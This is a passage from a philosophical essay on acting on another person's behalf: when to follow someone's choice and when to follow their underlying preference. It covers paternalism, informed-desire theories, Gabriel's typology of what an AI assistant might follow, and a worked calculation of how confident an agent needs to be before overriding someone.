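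However, handing over a decision is itself a choice, like leaving the dictator game for $9. The $2 is what she would give up to avoid handing the decision over. If somebody took the decision from her without asking, she might lose more than $2, or less if what she disliked was being the one who gave it up.

Freundt and Herz (2025), in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice of Autonomy*, found that a taste for making one's own decisions was widespread in large general-population samples from nine countries, though its strength differed starkly between them. Within countries, it was stronger among people who placed a higher value on self-reliance and personal identity. Ferreira, in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, reports experiments in France and Japan that compared independence from others, power over them, and self-reliance as possible motives. Only self-reliance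 had a significant effect in either country. A doctoral thesis, *On the economic value of decision rights* (2023), likewise found that aversion to paternalism was not a significant motive.

If self-reliance is the main motive, tact will not always help an agent. Even if he avoids seeming bossy, a woman who wanted to manage by herself still hasn't done so. These results don't show that people never mind paternalism, though, since respondents in Bernheim and colleagues' surveys expected compulsory health reminders to anger them more than voluntary ones.

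People may also want to keep control even when a delegate would earn them more. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) studied negotiations in which people could use AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that negotiated for them. Some who preferred the adviser said they liked having full control. The researchers suggest that losing the decision may discourage people from delegating, but they describe the evidence as tentative. They deliberately did not tell participants how well the AI performed, so some may instead have avoided delegating because they doubted its ability.

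### Giving her what she would not take

The main argument for following the preference behind a choice is that copying the choice can leave a person with its drawback but not its benefit. If the waiter serves the grandmother the small slice, she gets less cake but hasn't been generous, because she never gave anything up.

Defenders of this policy often add that she would thank the agent afterwards, as Ruth was glad of her stairlift. *On Behalf of Another*, an outline of a philosophy dissertation about acting for other people, objects that later approval can't justify an act if the act itself produced that approval. Parents who manipulate a child thoroughly enough may guarantee that she later approves of how they treated her, but her approval doesn't make the treatment right.

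The objection is sound, but gratitude can still be evidence of something the person wanted all along. The tourist already wanted to stay alive when he was pulled back from the bus. Ruth's delight is harder to interpret. She may always have hoped that her children would insist, or she may have changed her mind once she found the stairlift so useful. An agent who expects thanks should ask which of the person's present wishes would make her grateful.

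Groll describes a case much like the last mango. Ernest is deep in debt and desperately wants his friend Sabina to pay it off, but he is too embarrassed to ask. He would like her to pay it without consulting him or considering what he wants. Sabina does so, because she never thinks about his wishes. Ernest gets what he hoped for, but Groll thinks Sabina's attitude is paternalistic because she matched his will only by luck.

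No friend could grant the whole of Ernest's wish *because* he wanted it, since part of the wish is that she not consider what he wants. But an embarrassed person usually needs only to be spared the question. A friend with good reason to believe Ernest would welcome the money can act on his wishes and still pay the debt without asking him.

Groll argues that not every present is paternalistic, even though someone who buys a friend a present acts for the friend's good without waiting for an order. Givers ordinarily rely on tacit permission, and they need it. The friend can withdraw this permission, for instance by showing that she hates or resents the presents. A host who gives a guest the last mango can rely on the same kind of permission, as long as he stops when she makes it clear that she doesn't want it.

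Groll also asks what makes some paternalism objectionable. In his example, Eleanor owns a company and bans trans fats from its cafeteria for her employees' good, although they unanimously oppose the ban. Zella introduces the same ban at her company, also for her employees' good, after they petition her for it. Neither owner believes she needs her employees' permission. He thinks only Eleanor acts wrongly, because she acts partly on the belief that her employees are not judging soundly.

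By this standard, the host doesn't insult his guest when he hands her the mango. He may think she was right to leave it when she would have had to take it herself, and he changes only who takes it. An adviser who secretly moves a client's savings into shares because he finds her too timid is in Eleanor's position, even if the shares do well. Groll admits that he hasn't explained why this is wrong when the adviser is right about the client, which he says would require an account of what is valuable about autonomy. Someone who thinks that only well-being matters may deny that it is wrong.

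### What a better-informed self would want

A reconstruction can go further than predicting what a person would say today. The philosopher Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for someone is what he would want for his actual self if he were fully informed and perfectly rational. Railton imagined Lonnie, an ill and homesick traveller who craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

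The informed Lonnie advises the real Lonnie and takes the real Lonnie's limits into account. Similarly, a woman's informed self might know every street in Lisbon and need no map, but she would want her actual self to carry one. This theory appeals to an agent because it lets him correct a person's errors without replacing her tastes with his own.

The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubt that anyone could be the fully informed adviser. To compare the lives open to a person, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. Sobel argued that this is impossible for some lives. Part of what it is like to live in a closed religious community may be not knowing how other people live, and someone who remembers many other lives can't experience that. If she forgets each life before trying the next, it is unclear how she can compare them all at the end. Sobel also suggested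 that the adviser might find her actual self's life so limited that she would rather it ended, as some people would rather die than live with severe brain damage.

Rosati worries that this adviser might lack authority. Someone who had absorbed so many lives might have a very different personality from the woman she was supposed to advise. The woman could then reasonably ask why she should accept this person's opinion about how to live.

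These objections do little to undermine modest corrections. Lonnie needs to learn one fact about dehydration, and he doesn't have to sample every possible life to see why it matters to him. The objections are much more serious for an agent who claims that a nun would have chosen marriage if she had known what it was like.

*On Behalf of Another* raises a further difficulty that would remain even if the adviser were perfect. It treats acting for someone as a joint venture for which both people may be responsible, so the agent can't assign all the responsibility to the other person's idealised wishes. He should imagine how the two of them would negotiate in good faith, when each might influence the other and both might change their aims. Helen would then imagine telling her mother how much she wanted to pay for the rehabilitation, and imagine Ruth's reply. This suits a family whose members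 care about one another's wishes. It is riskier when the agent has something to gain, because he imagines both sides of the negotiation.

The outline also distinguishes an agent from an adviser. Good advice has to be something the person can bring herself to follow, but this limit doesn't apply to an agent, because he is the one who acts. If the grandmother can't bring herself to take the big slice, there is little point in advising her to, but the waiter can still serve it to her. So an agent who consults her better-informed self has to ask what she would want *him* to do, because the answer to what she should do may be to take the small slice.

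### What software might follow

Designers of AI systems face a similar choice. In 2020, the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished six things a system might follow. Suppose a woman at a conference orders lunch through a software assistant. She sees that one mango is left and tells the assistant to order her an apple.

| What the assistant follows | What it might order |
|---|---|
| Her instruction | An apple, even if the only one left is rotten |
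| Her intention | An apple that is fit to eat |
| Her revealed preferences | An apple, because she always leaves the last mango |
| Her informed preferences | The mango, if she would like the assistant to get it for her unasked |
| Her well-being | Whichever fruit is better for her |
| Moral values | An apple, if someone else has a better claim to the mango |

Gabriel defines informed preferences as what a person would want the *system* to do if she were rational and informed. The third and fourth rows can therefore differ even if she isn't ignorant of anything. She may know everything about the fruit and still leave a mango that she would be glad to receive. But she has also given a clear instruction, and an assistant would need very good grounds for thinking she didn't mean it before ignoring it.

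Gabriel objects to following revealed preferences because people sometimes choose things that harm them, and some want to hurt others or restrict how others live. Drawing on Sen, he adds that people adapt their wants to what they have been able to get. A woman who has always had little may ask for little, and an agent who follows her choices will keep her in the same position. Full information wouldn't fix all of these problems, since an informed and rational person can still be cruel. Gabriel therefore favours principles that let a person direct the system but limit what it may do, and he thinks that people who disagree about morality need a fair way to choose these principles.

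*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to making preferences the target at all. It argues that preferences fail to capture the rich meaning of human values, and that a single scale of utility ignores the possibility that some values can't be measured against one another. If a record shows only that Ruth ranks refusing the treatment above accepting it, for example, Helen can't tell whether Ruth is refusing out of pride, principle or concern for her grandchildren, and Helen needs to know this to decide. According to IEAI (2026), a research brief, developers still train models on preferences from people or other models, in some cases by having options ranked and compared.

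### The considerations in order

An agent can use different policies for different decisions. Which one he should use depends on facts about the person and the case, and some of those facts can settle the question before he considers the rest.

He should first consider whether he can ask her. If he can, and asking won't distort her answer, he has no good reason to guess. If asking about the present decision would make her the one choosing, he may be able to ask about an earlier one instead. For example, he could ask how she felt the last time somebody pressed food on her.

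If she is competent to make the decision and it is hers to make, her answer settles it. Competence depends on the decision. A patient who can't weigh up the risks of surgery may still be able to say whether she wants the window open. If she isn't competent, what she says still counts as part of her good, as Carl's refusal did, but her agent has to weigh it.

Sometimes a competent person says no but hopes to be overruled. Her agent shouldn't act on suspicion alone, because anyone who wants to override a refusal can claim it wasn't sincere. He needs a sign from her or from a custom she shares. For example, where everyone refuses the first offer of food, a first refusal isn't yet a decision. Ruth's stairlift is a weaker sign, because her children installed it against her stated wishes and learned only afterwards that she was pleased. If Ruth were awake and competent and refused the rehabilitation,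 Helen could plead with her but would have to accept her answer.

If he can't ask her, or she is no longer competent, he should look for an instruction she gave while competent and interpret it using her reasons, if he knows them. The law also usually puts such instructions first for incapacitated patients. *On Behalf of Another* defends encouraging patients to write instructions even if this doesn't help surrogates predict their wishes more accurately, because writing them starts a negotiation between the patient and whoever will act for her. In that conversation, the surrogate can also ask about things a form seldom covers, such as whether she would mind if her family spent more on her than she would allow.

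When there is neither an answer nor an instruction, he has to work out why her choice might differ from what she would like done for her:

| Why she would choose as she does | What her agent should do |
|---|---|
| She has a fact wrong | Tell her, or act on the corrected fact if he can't reach her |
| She dislikes being the one who takes it | Give it to her |
| She thinks somebody else should have it | Follow her choice |
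| She wants to do it herself | Leave it to her, and help if she needs help |
| He can't tell | Follow her choice unless he is confident enough of her preference |

Whether an agent follows her choice, her preference or a reconstruction, her obligations to other people limit what the agent may do for her, just as Norma's obligations limited what her agent could take. If the mango belongs to somebody else, the agent shouldn't take it, whether or not she would enjoy it.

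Finally, he should consider whether he can undo the act. Ruth's children could have had the stairlift taken out if she had hated it, which made it reasonable to try. An irreversible operation requires much better evidence. He should also consider who would have to undo the act. If the guest has to put the mango back in front of everyone, the host has given her the kind of public choice he meant to spare her.

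### How sure the agent has to be

How confident an agent needs to be depends on the decision. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) makes a related point about delegating decisions to AI. Being willing to delegate every kind of decision requires an AI whose values almost perfectly match one's own. But it can be rational to delegate particular kinds of decision to an AI with moderately different values, if its better knowledge or wider reach brings enough benefit.

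The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. A woman has never thrown herself a birthday party. Her son suspects that she would love one but thinks it vain to organise her own. If he is right, a party will be worth 10 points to her. If he is wrong, she will spend an evening trapped in a room full of guests and lose 30. Either way she loses 2, because he has taken a decision about her own birthday out of her hands. Having no party is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that he is right, then

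value of the party = 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) − 2 = 40*p* − 32

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than 0.8, so he must be more than 80% sure. In general, he should go ahead only if

*p* > (loss if wrong + cost of overriding her) ÷ (gain if right + loss if wrong)

The threshold is high mainly because a mistake loses three times as many points as a success gains. Even if she didn't mind losing the decision, he would have to be more than 75% sure. If she cared a great deal about running her own life, and losing the decision took away 6 points instead of 2, he would have to be more than 90% sure. If she could easily leave a party she disliked, so that a mistake lost only 5 points, he would have to be only about 47% sure.

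The agent's confidence also has to be justified, and surrogates in the medical studies were right only about 68% of the time. The son's task may be easier because he has known his mother all his life, or it may be harder because he has to predict how she would feel about something she has never chosen.

He could ask her instead. Suppose asking loses 1 point, because it spoils the surprise, and a party she has agreed to is still worth 10. If she answers frankly, he will hold a party only when she wants one, and he won't have overridden her. Asking is then worth 10*p* − 1, which is more than going ahead without asking, however sure he is. It is also better than doing nothing if the chance that she wants a party is above 10%.

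But she may not answer frankly. If saying yes to a party feels to her much like organising one, she will turn it down even if she would love it. The table is based on the assumptions that she never says yes to a party she doesn't want and that he accepts her answer.

| What the son does | Value if he is 70% sure | Value if he is 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Holds the party without asking | −4 | 4 |
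| Asks, and she is always frank | 6 | 8 |
| Asks, and she admits to wanting a party half the time | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Asks, and she always says no | −1 | −1 |

In the last row, asking is worse than doing nothing, because he spoils the surprise and learns nothing. He still has to make the original choice, and should hold the party only if he is more than 80% sure she wants it. If there is a 50% chance that she would admit to wanting it, asking is still his best option until he is about 89% sure.

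Asking is worse still with the last mango, because it can spoil the result even when the guest says yes. If the host asks whether she wants it and she accepts, she becomes the person who took the last mango, and she may enjoy it less than if he had put it on her plate.

Asking and then ignoring the answer is usually the worst policy. If the mother has said no, her son openly defies her by throwing a party, and the harm from overriding her will be much more than 2. Once that harm reaches 10, it cancels everything she could gain, so no degree of confidence would justify the party. A son who expects a polite refusal and is sure enough that she would love a party should therefore decide before he asks.

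The numbers also assume that her enjoyment, her embarrassment and her loss of control can all go on one scale, an assumption that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* questions. Groll would object to the 2 in particular, because it treats her will as one more downside for her son to weigh. That is reasonable while she has made no decision and he can rely on the tacit permission that people give their families, but it would be wrong if the person had decided. If Bob's doctor used the same numbers and was 95% sure that he would later be glad of the feeding tube, the operation would come out 6 points ahead, but she still must not perform it.
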